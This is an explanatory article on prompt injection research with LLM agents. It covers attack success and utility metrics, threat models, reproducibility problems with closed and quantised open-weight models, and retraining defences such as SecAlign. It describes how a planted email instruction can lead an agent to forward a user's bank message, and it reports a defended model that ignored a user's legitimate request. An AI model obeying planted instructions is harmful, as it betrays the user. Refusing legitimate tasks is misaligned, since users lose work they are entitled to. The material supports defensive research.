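# Open-weight models in prompt injection research: reproducible security tests of LLM agents and the disclosure of attack details

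## What a prompt injection test measures, and what an open-weight model is

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model (LLM), a program that generates text in response to text. The attacker hides an instruction in material the software will read, such as a web page, an email or a shared document, and the attack works if the software follows the instruction. Before developers connected language models to tools, an attack could only spoil an answer. An LLM agent is a language model that reads outside material and acts through tools such as email, files or a browser, so a hidden instruction can make it send a message or transfer money. Researchers have proposed many defences, which they test by attacking them. They often use open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, so that others can repeat the test.

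### An agent reads its user's email

Suppose an office worker asks an agent, which can also send messages, to summarise the unread messages in her inbox. One of them is from a stranger and looks mostly like a delivery notice, but in the middle the stranger has written an instruction for the agent to forward the latest message from the company's bank to an outside address. The attack succeeds if the agent forwards the bank's message, whether or not the worker notices.

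The summary is the user task. The forwarding is the attacker's goal, which *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a public benchmark of simulated offices, banks and travel agencies, calls the injection task. The stranger's email is the injection point, where an outsider can plant text that the agent will later read.

Such a sentence can have an effect because of how the agent's working loop operates. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop as starting with two trusted texts, the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and the user's request. The model produces a tool call, in this case "open the inbox". The surrounding software executes the call and adds the result to the model's context, the text from which the model produces its next step, and the loop repeats. By the second round, the context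 holds the developer's instructions, the office worker's request and the stranger's sentence in one sequence. Special markers show where each part begins, but nothing in the model's architecture keeps the parts separate, as *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) points out. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes the result as a mismatch of authority, because the stranger's text can steer the agent even though he has no right to direct it and need not be present.

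In the email case the user is the victim, but in a jailbreak the user is the attacker, who tries to make a model break its maker's rules, for instance to obtain information that the maker trained it to withhold. Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about language models, complained that people keep using "prompt injection" to mean jailbreaking. The difference matters for testing because a model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests has no particular reason to refuse to forward an email. Agents do that every day, and only the source of the instruction is wrong. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025), a defence that retrains the model itself, therefore assumes a benign user and leaves out jailbreaks. It also leaves out direct prompt injection, in which a user types text meant to override the developer's system prompt. The email case is indirect prompt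 injection, and below "prompt injection" always means that kind.

### Counting hijacked runs and finished tasks

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack trials in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. Utility is the share of the user's legitimate tasks that the agent completes. Researchers usually measure utility both with no attack present (benign utility) and with the planted text in place (utility under attack). *Kairos* (2026), a recent defence paper, measures both.

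A hypothetical test pairs each of 20 user tasks in the office worker's mailbox with each of 5 attacker goals, giving 100 attack trials. An undefended agent finishes 16 of the 20 tasks when nobody attacks, so its benign utility is 80%. In the 100 attack trials, it carries out the attacker's goal 40 times, for an attack success rate (ASR) of 40%, and finishes the user's task 60 times, for a utility under attack of 60%.

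The two counts can overlap. If an agent forwards the bank's message and then delivers a correct summary, Chen and colleagues still count the attack as successful. Suppose 15 of the 40 hijacked runs also finish the office worker's task. By the definition in *Kairos*, utility under attack is still 60%. Debenedetti and colleagues define it as the share of trials in which the agent solves the task without any harmful side effect of the attack, which excludes those 15 runs and gives 45%. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) calls this stricter figure the Secure Utility Rate, and treats an attack as failed if the agent warns the user, since the user may then decide to stop. Readers have to check these definitions before comparing "utility" or "ASR" across papers.

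We can now add three more invented agents to the test: one that refuses every request, one that runs on a weak model and often bungles its tool calls, and one with a reasonable defence. The last column uses the looser definition.

| Agent | Benign utility | ASR | Utility under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 16 of 20 (80%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |
| Refuses everything | 0 of 20 (0%) | 0 of 100 (0%) | 0 of 100 (0%) |
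| Weak model | 5 of 20 (25%) | 8 of 100 (8%) | 22 of 100 (22%) |
| Defended | 15 of 20 (75%) | 5 of 100 (5%) | 70 of 100 (70%) |

Judged by attack success rate (ASR) alone, an agent that refuses every request gets the best score, even though it is useless. A weak model can also look nearly as safe as a defended one because it tries to follow the attacker's instructions and fails. Debenedetti and colleagues offer this explanation for the low ASR of less capable models.

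Chen and colleagues report a real case of an agent that does nothing. A user asked a Llama model, trained to ignore planted instructions, to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment, and the model returned an empty message. During training, the simulated injections had always come at the end of the data, so the model had learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, which in this case was the user's. A test that reported only ASR would have missed this fault. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) criticizes InjecAgent, an earlier benchmark, for reporting ASR without any utility figure.

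Even the choice between the two utility columns can favour one design over another. The defence in *AgentArmor* (2025) rejects the whole run when it detects an attack, which also ends the user's task. The paper therefore compares defences on utility without an attack. That is fair to its design, but it hides the fact that anyone who can email the office worker could stop her summaries by including an attack in the email.

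Testers also need to define a trial. Suppose they try three wordings of each planted instruction on 100 task-and-goal pairs, which makes 300 trials. If 90 trials succeed, the ASR is 30%. But if at least one wording succeeded on 55 of the 100 pairs, the same runs give an ASR of 55% when counted by pairs. Both figures are correct. The first measures how often a single attempt works, and the second measures how often an attacker with three attempts succeeds at least once.

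Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, using jailbreaks as their example, that an attack success rate (ASR) describes only the attacks, settings and judgements of success used to measure it. A claim that one agent is safer than another also covers attacks that nobody ran, so it needs an argument that the tested attacks represent them. To make that argument, a researcher has to specify what counts as success, which attacker goals are of interest and under what conditions the attacker works.

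### Open-weight, closed and open-source models

A model's weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it on their own machines. The weights of a closed model stay with the provider, and users send text to the provider's service and receive text back. One company can offer both kinds. OpenAI, known for its closed models, announced the open-weight family gpt-oss in August 2025, and the announcement prompted the OECD's *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models*.

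"Open source" is a stricter label. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, requires three components in version 1.0 of its definition for AI:

- the parameters, under open terms
- the complete code used to train and run the system
- information about the training data, detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

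A developer who cannot share the training data may keep them private but must describe them fully. Downloadable weights alone do not make a model open-source. Security papers often use the term more loosely. Debenedetti and colleagues, for example, list Meta's Llama 3 as open-source, though Meta released it without the training data.

Licences also vary. The analyst firm RedMonk surveyed 40 downloadable models and found that half had licences that the Open Source Initiative has not approved. A research group has to read a model's licence before publishing a retrained copy.

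The weights are the most important part for a prompt injection test because they let a researcher run the model, attack it and retrain it. Without the training data, however, she cannot check whether the model had already seen the benchmark, or trace a weakness back to the examples that caused it. The outcome also depends on the rest of the agent, including the system prompt, the tools and the software that connects the components, none of which come with a downloaded model.

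### Repeatability, reproduction and generalisation

When authors say that they chose an open-weight model for reproducibility, they may have any of three aims in mind.

A test is repeatable if a second laboratory, using the same model files, the same 100 trials and the same code, also counts about 40 hijacked runs. A matching count shows that the first laboratory reported its experiment correctly, but not that the experiment was well designed, because a badly designed test can be just as repeatable.

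Reproduction means reaching the same finding with an independently built set-up. The second laboratory reads the paper, builds its own mailbox, writes its own attacks and tests whether the defence still lowers the ASR by a similar amount. The exact percentages will differ, but if the effect vanishes, the original result probably depended partly on a detail of the first set-up that the paper left out.

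A finding generalises if it also holds on another model. The office worker's employer may use a closed model that neither laboratory tested, and she wants to know whether the defence would protect her on that model.

Open weights help most directly with repeatability, since two laboratories can hold identical copies of the model. They also help with reproduction by removing one possible cause of disagreement, a difference in the model tested. They do little for generalisation, because repeating a test on one model provides evidence only about that model.

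### The threat model

An attack rate also means little until the reader knows what the attacker could do. A threat model states this in advance. For the email case it would have these parts:

- What the attacker controls: the text of emails sent to the office worker. He cannot alter her request or the system prompt.
- What he knows: perhaps nothing about the agent, perhaps its tools and prompt format, perhaps the model's weights.
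- What he wants: the bank's message, forwarded to his address.
- What he can spend: the number of attempts, the computing time and the money.
- What the defender trusts: here the user, the agent's own software and the model's provider.
- What counts as success: a forwarded message in the outbox, as opposed to a mere promise by the agent to send one.

Researchers disagree most about how much to assume the attacker knows. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks*, assume the attacker knows nothing about the agent's design, not even which model it uses. They argue that real attackers have little computing power or information and so rely on ready-made templates. Hofer and colleagues instead assume the attacker knows the agent's full design, including its prompt templates and tools. They distinguish white-box access,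 where the attacker also has the model's weights and can compute with them, from black-box access, where the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs.

Hofer and colleagues justify their assumption with a rule from nineteenth-century cryptography. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for a military cipher. The second was that the system, meaning its tables, codebooks and devices, must not depend on secrecy and could fall into enemy hands without harm. The key stayed secret, and the correspondents could change it at will. He reasoned that too many people in an army have to handle the equipment, and any of them might lose it. Kerckhoffs's principle, as engineers now call it, is that a system should stay secure when the attacker knows its design. The mathematician Claude Shannon later put it more bluntly as "the enemy knows the system" (quoted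 in Petitcolas, 2023, *Kerckhoffs’ Principle*).

The analogy with ciphers is imperfect, because a cipher has a small, easily replaced key and many defences against prompt injection have nothing like one. Some do, such as the defence Ji and colleagues describe, which wraps outside text in fresh, unpredictable markers on every request. Still, the principle suits published defences better than the assumption of an ignorant attacker does. Once the paper is out, anyone can read how the defence works, and if the model is open-weight, anyone can download that too. Testing against ready-made templates is a reasonable way to estimate how well a defence handles careless attackers, but it is weak evidence that the defence is secure.

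### Why a defence test produces attack material

Checking a defence properly therefore requires attacking it in ways that take the defence into account. Debenedetti and colleagues note that it is easy to build a defence that stops any one specific attack. A defence paper that others can verify thus tends to include working attacks, or enough detail to rebuild them. That material is dual-use, meaning that it can serve both protective and harmful purposes. The code that lets a second laboratory repeat the 100 email trials could also help someone trying to obtain the bank's message.

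Each step that makes a test easier to repeat, such as naming the exact model or releasing the planted texts, also saves an attacker some work, so the choice of model and the choice of what to publish belong to the same subject. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, designers should build systems that stay secure even when attackers know how they work. The principle does not settle how far a researcher should go in making a test repeatable after finding a system that fails this standard.

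Kerckhoffs had to make that decision himself. He believed that French experts were recommending ciphers that a practised codebreaker could solve in under an hour, and in the same article he announced a new method for breaking some of the most common ones. He wrote that he did not think this made him a bad citizen, since foreign enemies could exploit the weakness anyway. The army could replace its ciphers, and the provider of a closed model can repair it for every user at once. But nobody can recall the downloaded copies of an open-weight model, so a published attack will keep working on every copy that its owner leaves unchanged.

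## Fixing the model so that a test can be repeated

Suppose a second laboratory wants to rerun the 100 email trials with the first laboratory's code and a paper reporting that the agent ran on "GPT-4" or "Llama 2 7B". Each name covers several models, so the second laboratory has to guess which one the agent ran on. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) examined how often security papers leave the exact model unclear.

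They searched eight leading security and software engineering conferences from 2023 and 2024 and selected, from more than 1,000 candidates, the 72 papers in which a language model was essential to the work. About half of these study the security of language models, and the rest use models for jobs such as finding bugs in code. Two of the fifteen reviewers read each paper independently, checked it for nine common faults and then discussed their disagreements.

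The most frequent fault was "model ambiguity", where a paper gives too little detail for others to obtain the same model. The reviewers found it in 53 papers (73.6%) and partly in another nine (12.5%), which left out the details for only some of their models. None of the 62 papers discussed the problem.

A paper had to give the model's full identifier, its quantisation level, and its snapshot (one exact version, usually named by a date) or, for a downloaded model, its commit (one entry in the change history of a public repository). Quantisation means storing a model's weights at lower numerical precision, for example in 4 bits each instead of 16, so that the model runs on less memory. If any item was missing, the reviewers marked the fault as "present", unless only one version of the model existed. The 73.6% therefore includes both papers that gave only "GPT-4" and papers that named an exact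 version but left out the precision. The reviewers agreed with each other fairly well on this fault (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.69, where 0 means agreement by chance and 1 means perfect agreement). Practice may have improved since 2024, but peer review at good conferences did let these omissions through.

### Closed models change, then disappear

The provider of a closed model can change it at any time. Many short model names are aliases that the provider can point at a newer snapshot. In its *Changelog* for November 2026, OpenAI promises to regularly update the model behind its alias "chat-latest". If a paper gives only such an alias, readers cannot tell which model was tested.

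Dated snapshots solve this problem as long as they remain available. Evertz and colleagues measured how much the date matters. They put a secret key in a model's system prompt, told the model never to reveal it, and ran 1,000 attacks of 16 types to extract it. An attack succeeded if the key appeared in the reply. The attack success rate was 4.63% for the November 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5 Turbo and 16.11% for the January 2024 snapshot.

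A measured success rate varies by chance. The typical size of this variation, the standard error, is √(p(1−p)/n) for a success rate p and n independent trials. It is 0.7 and 1.2 percentage points for the two GPT-3.5 snapshots, and 1.3 points for the difference between them. The actual difference is 11.5 points, far more than chance would produce. Evertz and colleagues also call the smaller differences between other snapshots notable, but the evidence for these is weaker. GPT-4's rate fell from 9.56% to 8.05%, a difference only 1.2 times its standard error.

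Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud. According to Microsoft's *model retirements*, it would start moving customers on automatic updates from the older of those two GPT-3.5 snapshots to the newer one on 21 January 2025. A research group with that setting could have run the secret-keeping game with identical code before and after the switch and seen the ASR more than triple.

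Even an exact snapshot name identifies only the model. The provider may add its own system prompt or filters that block certain inputs and outputs, and can change these without changing the snapshot name. Evertz and colleagues therefore ask authors to state whether they used the provider's programming interface (API) or its web chat, since the two can differ in moderation and hidden instructions. In an injection test, the ASR can be low because the model ignored the planted text or because a filter removed it, and in the case of a filter the result would reveal little about the model.

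Eventually the provider withdraws the snapshot, as Anthropic did with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model that injection researchers used heavily. When the AgentDojo benchmark appeared in 2024, Invariant Labs, which helped build it, reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most resistant to prompt injection of the models it had tested. NIST, the US standards institute, later found that the model's upgraded snapshot resisted known agent attacks much better than the original. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company announced on 13 August 2025 that it would retire both snapshots, and did so on 28 October. Requests to them on Anthropic's own service now fail. Anthropic recommends Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a replacement, but running the old trials on that model would be a new experiment.

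Anthropic acknowledges that when it retires a model, researchers lose access to it for "ongoing and comparative studies". It has committed to preserving the weights and hopes to make past models available again, but has given no date. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates on their platforms, so a model may remain available there longer. But Anthropic promises only 60 days' notice before retiring a public model, and peer review of a paper can easily take longer than that.

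OpenAI usually gives at least six months' notice before shutting down a model, though for preview models it can be as little as two weeks. The quick-start example in Debenedetti and colleagues' AgentDojo uses a GPT-4o snapshot from May 2024, which OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists for shutdown on 23 October 2026. Evertz and colleagues tested ten OpenAI snapshots for *Chasing Shadows*. OpenAI scheduled eight of them to shut down by that same date and has since set 14 January 2027 for the other two. By then, about 13 months after the study appeared, outsiders will no longer be able to repeat the closed-model half of its experiment through OpenAI's standard service.

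The retirement notices can be unclear. In a thread on OpenAI's user forum, *Deprecation notice* (2026), one developer complained that the company had listed the alias "gpt-4-turbo" without saying what would happen to the snapshot behind it. The notice also gave an October shutdown date for a snapshot that OpenAI had already switched off in March.

### One open-weight name, two attack rates

Once a laboratory has downloaded an open-weight model, nobody can retire that copy. But the model's name alone does not identify the version, because the repository's owner can replace the files. Microsoft did this in June 2024 with the small model Phi-3 Mini, and the update improved its benchmark scores significantly. Microsoft published scores for both versions and documented the commit, so researchers can tell them apart. A paper that gives only the name "Phi-3 Mini" does not specify which version the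 researchers downloaded.

Quantised copies cause more trouble, because people other than the model's developer often make them. Evertz and colleagues played the secret-keeping game with copies from two sources. One was Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, which has its own library of model files. The other was TheBloke, an account that offers quantised versions of other developers' models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. The table gives the ASR for some of the precision levels they tested.

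| Model and source | 2-bit | 3-bit | 4-bit | 8-bit | Unquantised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B, Ollama | 69.52% | 40.95% | 15.49% | 14.29% | 18.21% |
| CodeLlama 7B, TheBloke | 67.35% | 70.41% | 58.16% | 63.27% | 19.39% |
| Llama 2 7B, Ollama | 1.61% | 8.05% | 4.02% | 5.73% | 6.14% |
| Llama 2 7B, TheBloke | 13.88% | 17.35% | 29.59% | 6.64% | 11.22% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Ollama | 32.33% | 22.59% | 16.87% | 10.04% | 21.18% |

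A paper could describe two of these files both as "CodeLlama 7B, 4-bit", but one leaked the secret in 15.49% of trials and the other in 58.16%.

With 1,000 trials each, the standard errors are 1.1 and 1.6 points, which combine to 1.9 points for the difference (the square root of the sum of their squares). The 42.7-point gap is 22 times that. However, all seven figures for CodeLlama from TheBloke correspond to whole numbers out of 98 (58.16% is 57 out of 98), so that file probably went through about 98 trials, not 1,000. Its standard error would then be 5.0 points and the combined one 5.1, and the gap would still be more than eight combined standard errors. Chance alone produces a gap of at least three standard errors about once in 370 comparisons.

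The formula also assumes independent trials, but attacks of the same type tend to succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, where every attack of one type had the same outcome, each file would provide only 16 independent results. The gap would still be about 2.8 standard errors, so noise is a poor explanation for it.

The unquantised copies scored 18.21% and 19.39%, a difference well within chance, so the two sources probably started from the same model. Lost precision from quantisation is unlikely to be the only reason the quantised copies differed. An 8-bit copy keeps much more of the original precision than a 4-bit copy, so its ASR should have been closer to that of the unquantised model, yet the secret still leaked in 63.27% of trials with TheBloke's 8-bit file. The package or the software that ran it may also have differed in some other way, but the experiment does not separate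 these causes.

Evertz and colleagues observe that models quantized to 2 or 3 bits seem more vulnerable. The results for CodeLlama and Llama 3.1 fit this pattern, but the 2-bit Llama 2 from Ollama had the lowest attack success rate (ASR) in the table. Perhaps quantization had degraded it too much to repeat the key, much as the weak email agent failed to follow the attacker's instructions correctly.

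The percentages show that two files with the same name and stated precision can behave very differently under attack. They do not show that quantisation weakens models in general, and the same study criticises papers for overgeneralising from one model to others. They are also not a basis for predicting how often an email agent would forward the bank's message, because these open-weight models are all small and date from 2023 and 2024, and the game is very different from an agent task. The attacker types directly to the model, which has no tools and no user's request to complete.

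The chat template, one of the less visible parts of such a package, is a small piece of code that assembles the model's context and inserts special markers between its parts. If the serving software uses the wrong template, the model receives markers that it did not see in training. Evertz and colleagues warn that incorrect markers can lower a model's performance and make an evaluation misleading. The risk is greater in an injection test because some defences train the model to treat text between certain markers as data. With the wrong template, such a defence might fail for reasons unrelated to the attack.

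A laboratory without its own hardware can rent an open-weight model from a hosting company, but it then gives up much of the advantage of open weights, because the host chooses the precision, the template and the serving software. The host could serve a 4-bit copy under the model's plain name to save memory, and the laboratory might never know. In another experiment, Evertz and colleagues used the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 through an API. Their list of model versions gives its quantisation as "not disclosed by provider", as it does for the closed models.

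### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee the same text

Two laboratories with identical files may still get different outputs. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible token, and the software picks one. The temperature setting controls how random that choice is. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, which should make the output repeatable, but in practice the same prompt often still produces different text.

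The reason starts with rounding, which can make the result of a long sum depend on the order of its terms. A computer that kept only three significant digits would get 1,000 if it added 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right, because it would round 1,004 down to 1,000 after each addition. If it added the two fours first, it would get 1,008 and round that up to 1,010. Real processors keep many more digits, but running a language model involves a vast number of such sums.

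In September 2025 the company Thinking Machines Lab argued that the same request can produce different results because servers process requests from several users together in batches. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is and affects how the software splits up its sums. Willison (2025) found this explanation convincing. Many engineers had blamed parallel processors, which can finish their parts of a sum in a random order, but the company argued that this seldom happens when a language model runs. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the calculation can be fully repeatable for a given batch and still give a different result when the same request is processed in another batch. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny change can reverse their order, and everything the model writes afterwards may differ. In an agent, the changed token might be part of a tool call,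 which would also change what the agent reads next.

LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) measured how batch size affects a model's output. LMSYS works on SGLang, a program for serving open-weight models. In 50 trials, the developers gave the open-weight model Qwen3-8B the same prompt in batches of different sizes and got three or four different outputs, depending on the low-level code they used. In a harder test that mixed prompts of several lengths at random, one length produced 18 different outputs.

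Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the routines so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With this change, Qwen3-8B gave identical output in 1,000 repeated runs, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026). LMSYS puts the slowdown of this original version at 61.5%. In LMSYS's own version, runs took 34.35% longer on average with two of the three sets of low-level code it tried, and 45% to 55% longer with the third. At its release, the LMSYS version did not yet support mixture-of-experts models, a common type of large model in which only part of the network processes each token. It could also split one model's calculations across at most two graphics processors (GPUs).

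A laboratory running a few hundred trials on its own machine can usually accept a wait that is a third longer. The delay matters more to a commercial service, because one customer's request can slow down everyone else's. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a server that produced 845 tokens per second for ten ordinary requests. When an eleventh request required repeatable output, the total fell to about 415. *LLM-42* proposes a faster method, which generates text at normal speed, checks it and redoes any part that fails the check. *CoRun* (2026) controls the size and shape of each calculation, and reports between 15% and 324% more output than with the rewritten routines. These methods reduce the slowdown, but researchers using someone else's server cannot assume that the operator has turned on any method for making output repeatable.

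Changing the GPU can have a similar effect. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compared token probabilities across several types of GPU and several batch sizes. Probabilities close to 0 or 1 hardly changed, while those between 0.2 and 0.8 changed significantly. The outcome of an injection trial may well depend on a token in that middle range, where the model is about as likely to continue the summary as to call the forwarding tool.

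At temperatures above 0, researchers often record a seed, a number that makes the random choices repeatable. This removes one source of variation, but the same random draw can still select a different token if a change of batch or GPU has shifted the probabilities. Some closed models no longer offer these controls. Anthropic rejects any temperature other than the default on its newer models, starting with Claude 4.7, and the October 2026 version of its API removes the setting. Researchers who ran a test at temperature 0 on Claude 3.5 Sonnet therefore cannot repeat it at that setting on the recommended replacement.

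How much this matters depends on why a laboratory repeats the test. Two runs can word the office worker's summary differently and still have the same outcome, because both leave the bank's message alone. If some trials do change outcome, changes in opposite directions partly cancel out in the total. A laboratory that only wants to confirm an ASR of about 40% can run the test several times and report the spread, but one that wants to know why trial 37 succeeded needs repeatable inference to reproduce that exact run.

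### The judge can change too

A script can score some tests, for example by checking the outbox to see whether the bank's message was sent. Other attacker goals are vaguer, such as slanting a summary in favour of one supplier, and researchers often use another language model to judge whether the attack succeeded. The attack success rate then depends on both models, so a new version of the judge can change the result even if the agent behaves exactly as before.

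Another experiment by Evertz and colleagues gives an idea of how large this effect could be. They rebuilt a published system for detecting hateful posts, whose paper had identified the model only as "GPT-4", and tested it with three model versions. The June 2023 snapshot detected 82.05% of the hateful posts, a January 2024 preview detected 41.03%, and GPT-4.1 detected 61.54%. The later versions applied a stricter definition of hate, so they classified some abusive posts as merely toxic. Judging whether an attack succeeded is a different task, but it can also involve applying a loosely worded category to a text. If a judge recognised only half as many successful attacks as its predecessor, an ASR of 40% would become 20%.

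Evertz and colleagues recommend checking a meaningful sample of the judge's verdicts by hand and reporting how often the human checkers agree with each other. Using an open-weight judge also helps, because a test that pairs an open-weight agent with a closed judge can't be repeated once the provider retires the judge.

### What a paper needs to record

Downloadable weights make it possible to repeat a test exactly, but a second laboratory can do so only if the first recorded enough detail. The table lists what a record should contain. Evertz and colleagues recommend many of these entries, and the entries on hardware and batches follow from the work on temperature 0.

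| Entry | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Dated snapshot, never an alias alone | Repository, commit and any further training |
| Precision | Usually undisclosed, which the paper should state | Quantisation level, method and the source of the file |
| Access | Provider or platform, API or web chat, dates of the runs | Serving software and version, GPU type and number; for a rented model, the host and dates |
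| Prompts | System prompt and tool descriptions, with a note that the provider may add hidden text | System prompt, tool descriptions and chat template |
| Generation | Every setting the API accepts | Temperature, other sampling settings, length limits, seed, batch size and whether repeatable inference was on |
| Judge | The same details for the judge, its instructions and the results of human checks | The same |
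| Benchmark | Version or commit, and any changed tasks | The same |

The last row is easy to overlook, but two papers that both report an ASR "on AgentDojo" may have run different sets of trials. The U.S. Department of Commerce lists a modified version of AgentDojo that fixes bugs, removes poor tasks and adds new attacks, including some that try to steal large amounts of data. Most of the fixes and some of the new attacks have since gone into the main version.

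Exact commit codes also help readers resolve labelling mistakes that would be hard to resolve from model names alone. The list of model versions for the secret-keeping game has two rows labelled "Llama 2 7b" and none for CodeLlama, so one label is probably wrong. But the two rows give different commit codes, which a reader can look up to find which model each belongs to.

Evertz and colleagues also released their code in a permanent archive, with files that recreate the software environment. They warn that some results may still vary slightly between runs, on both local models and APIs.

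For a closed model, the most durable record is a full transcript of every trial. After the provider retires the model, nobody can run new trials on it, but readers with the transcripts can still count the 40 hijacked runs again or have a different judge assess them. The transcripts also contain the text of every attack that worked.

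## What access to the weights lets researchers do

A laboratory needs only a fixed copy of a model to repeat a test. Access to the weights also lets researchers retrain the model to ignore planted instructions, read its internal activations to detect an injection, and calculate which changes to a planted text would make an attack more likely to succeed. Outsiders who can only exchange text with a provider's service cannot do any of this with the provider's model.

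### Three levels of access

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences and split black-box access in two, which gives three levels of access to a model:

- **White-box access:** the attacker has the model's architecture and weights, can observe its internal states and can compute gradients. A gradient gives the direction and rate at which an output would change if someone slightly altered an input or a weight.
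- **Black-box access with probabilities:** the attacker can send any input and sees how probable the model found each possible token, but nothing further inside.
- **Black-box access to outputs only:** the attacker sees the finished text.

A laboratory running an open-weight model can test at any of these levels. With a closed model, the provider decides whether customers see probabilities.

A defender can have more access to a model than the attacker does. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) studies detectors that read a model's internal state. The defender therefore needs white-box access, while the attacker controls only the outside text. Gupta and Tembey call this setup realistic for a company that runs an open-weight model itself.

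### Training a model to ignore planted instructions

In the email case, the agent's model has learned to follow instructions wherever they appear. StruQ, an early defence, retrained models to answer the user's request when the input contained planted instructions, but never showed them examples of wrong answers. In *SecAlign*, Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) argued that this left the models poorly prepared for unfamiliar attacks, and noted that attacks with optimised wording still succeeded against StruQ more than half the time. Their defence, SecAlign, trains models on both right and wrong answers. Meta-SecAlign was trained with an improved version of this method.

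In the first step of the Meta-SecAlign recipe, Chen and colleagues add a role named "input" for outside text to the roles that the chat template already marks off, such as the system prompt and the user's messages. For example, a developer puts an office worker's request in the user role and a stranger's email in the input role. The training teaches the model not to follow instructions in the input role. The developer has to sort the text correctly, because the method offers no protection if the agent must work out which text to trust.

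The researchers then build preference pairs. Suppose a training example asks for a summary of a delivery notice. The researchers insert an unrelated instruction from the same dataset into the notice, such as a request to name three rivers. The desirable response summarizes the notice, and the undesirable one lists rivers. Nobody has to label the pairs by hand, because the rule about whose instructions count determines which response is better. Chen and colleagues built 19,157 such examples from a public dataset of general instructions, not agent tasks.

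Training then uses Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which minimises the average of this loss over all examples:

L = −log σ( β · [ log( π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − log( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ) ] )

- x is the input with the planted instruction, y⁺ the desirable response and y⁻ the undesirable one.
- π(y|x) is the probability of response y under the model in training, and π₀(y|x) is its probability under a frozen copy from before training. Each ratio measures how much training has raised or lowered the probability of a response.
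- β, here 0.1, sets how quickly the loss falls as the two ratios move apart. A smaller β lets the model drift further from the original.
- σ is a function that converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and −log turns a value near 1 into a small loss.

At the start, both ratios are 1, their logarithms are 0, and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. If training makes the summary 10 times as probable and the list of rivers a thousandth as probable, the bracket equals 2.3 + 6.9 = 9.2. Multiplying by β gives 0.92, applying σ gives 0.72, and the loss falls to about 0.34. In a response of 100 tokens, a thousandfold drop requires each token's probability to fall by only about 7%.

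StruQ's loss was simply −log π(y⁺|x), which contains no term for the undesirable response.

The method leaves the original weights in place and learns a correction to add to them. A developer can later scale this correction down to move the model back towards its undefended state without retraining. Training the 70-billion-parameter version took seven hours on eight high-end GPUs, which is within reach of many research groups but not of a hobbyist.

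### A loss of utility in the first recipe

Meta-SecAlign changes two details of SecAlign's training data. It puts the planted instruction at the beginning of the outside text in half of the examples, whereas SecAlign always put it at the end. For the desirable responses, it uses the undefended model's own responses to the clean input instead of those in the dataset, so the model does not have to learn a new style while it learns to ignore planted instructions.

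Chen and colleagues tested both recipes on Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. They also tested the new one on several other models, including Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B. WASP is a benchmark for agents that browse the web. In SEP, each of about 9,000 texts has a different harmless instruction planted in it.

| Measure | Llama, undefended | Llama, SecAlign | Llama, Meta-SecAlign | Qwen, undefended | Qwen, Meta-SecAlign |
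|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo utility | 59.8% | 6.2% | 84.5% | 89.7% | 87.6% |
| AgentDojo ASR | 14.7% | 0% | 1.9% | 26.7% | 2.2% |
| WASP utility | 62.2% | 45.9% | 59.5% | – | – |
| SEP ASR | 99.7% | 12.4% | 4.0% | 98.9% | 6.4% |

SecAlign had an attack success rate (ASR) of 0% on AgentDojo, but the agent completed only 6 of the benchmark's 97 user tasks. When the researchers trained the model on its own responses but kept every planted instruction at the end, utility reached only 15.5%. Varying the position as well raised utility to 84.5%, so most of the damage came from the fixed position.

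The final figure is well above the undefended model's 59.8%, which is odd because the defence is meant only to preserve utility. In the logs, the undefended Llama often failed to produce a usable tool call or kept restarting the same calls, and training removed both problems. Chen and colleagues cannot explain why, because Meta has not published the details of Llama's later training stages. Utility fell slightly on Qwen, so the gain seems specific to this Llama model.

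WASP provides weaker evidence that the defense preserves utility. It has 37 tasks without an attack, so the drop from 62.2% to 59.5% represents a single task, and the 95% confidence interval around each figure is more than 30 percentage points wide. The "undefended" AgentDojo runs on Llama also had some protection, because the software repeated the user's request after each tool result. Without that reminder, the attack success rate was 23.0% for the undefended model and 2.3% for Meta-SecAlign. The Qwen results apply to the model with step-by-step reasoning turned off, whereas many agents would run it with reasoning on.

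The original SecAlign paper reported utility similar to that of the undefended models. Testing a small model on general questions could easily lead to that conclusion. SecAlign lowers Llama-3.1-8B's score on AlpacaEval2, a test of general instruction-following, only from 31.2% to 30.7%. But the 70B model's score falls from 44.2% to 38.7%, and the full loss of utility appears on agent tasks.

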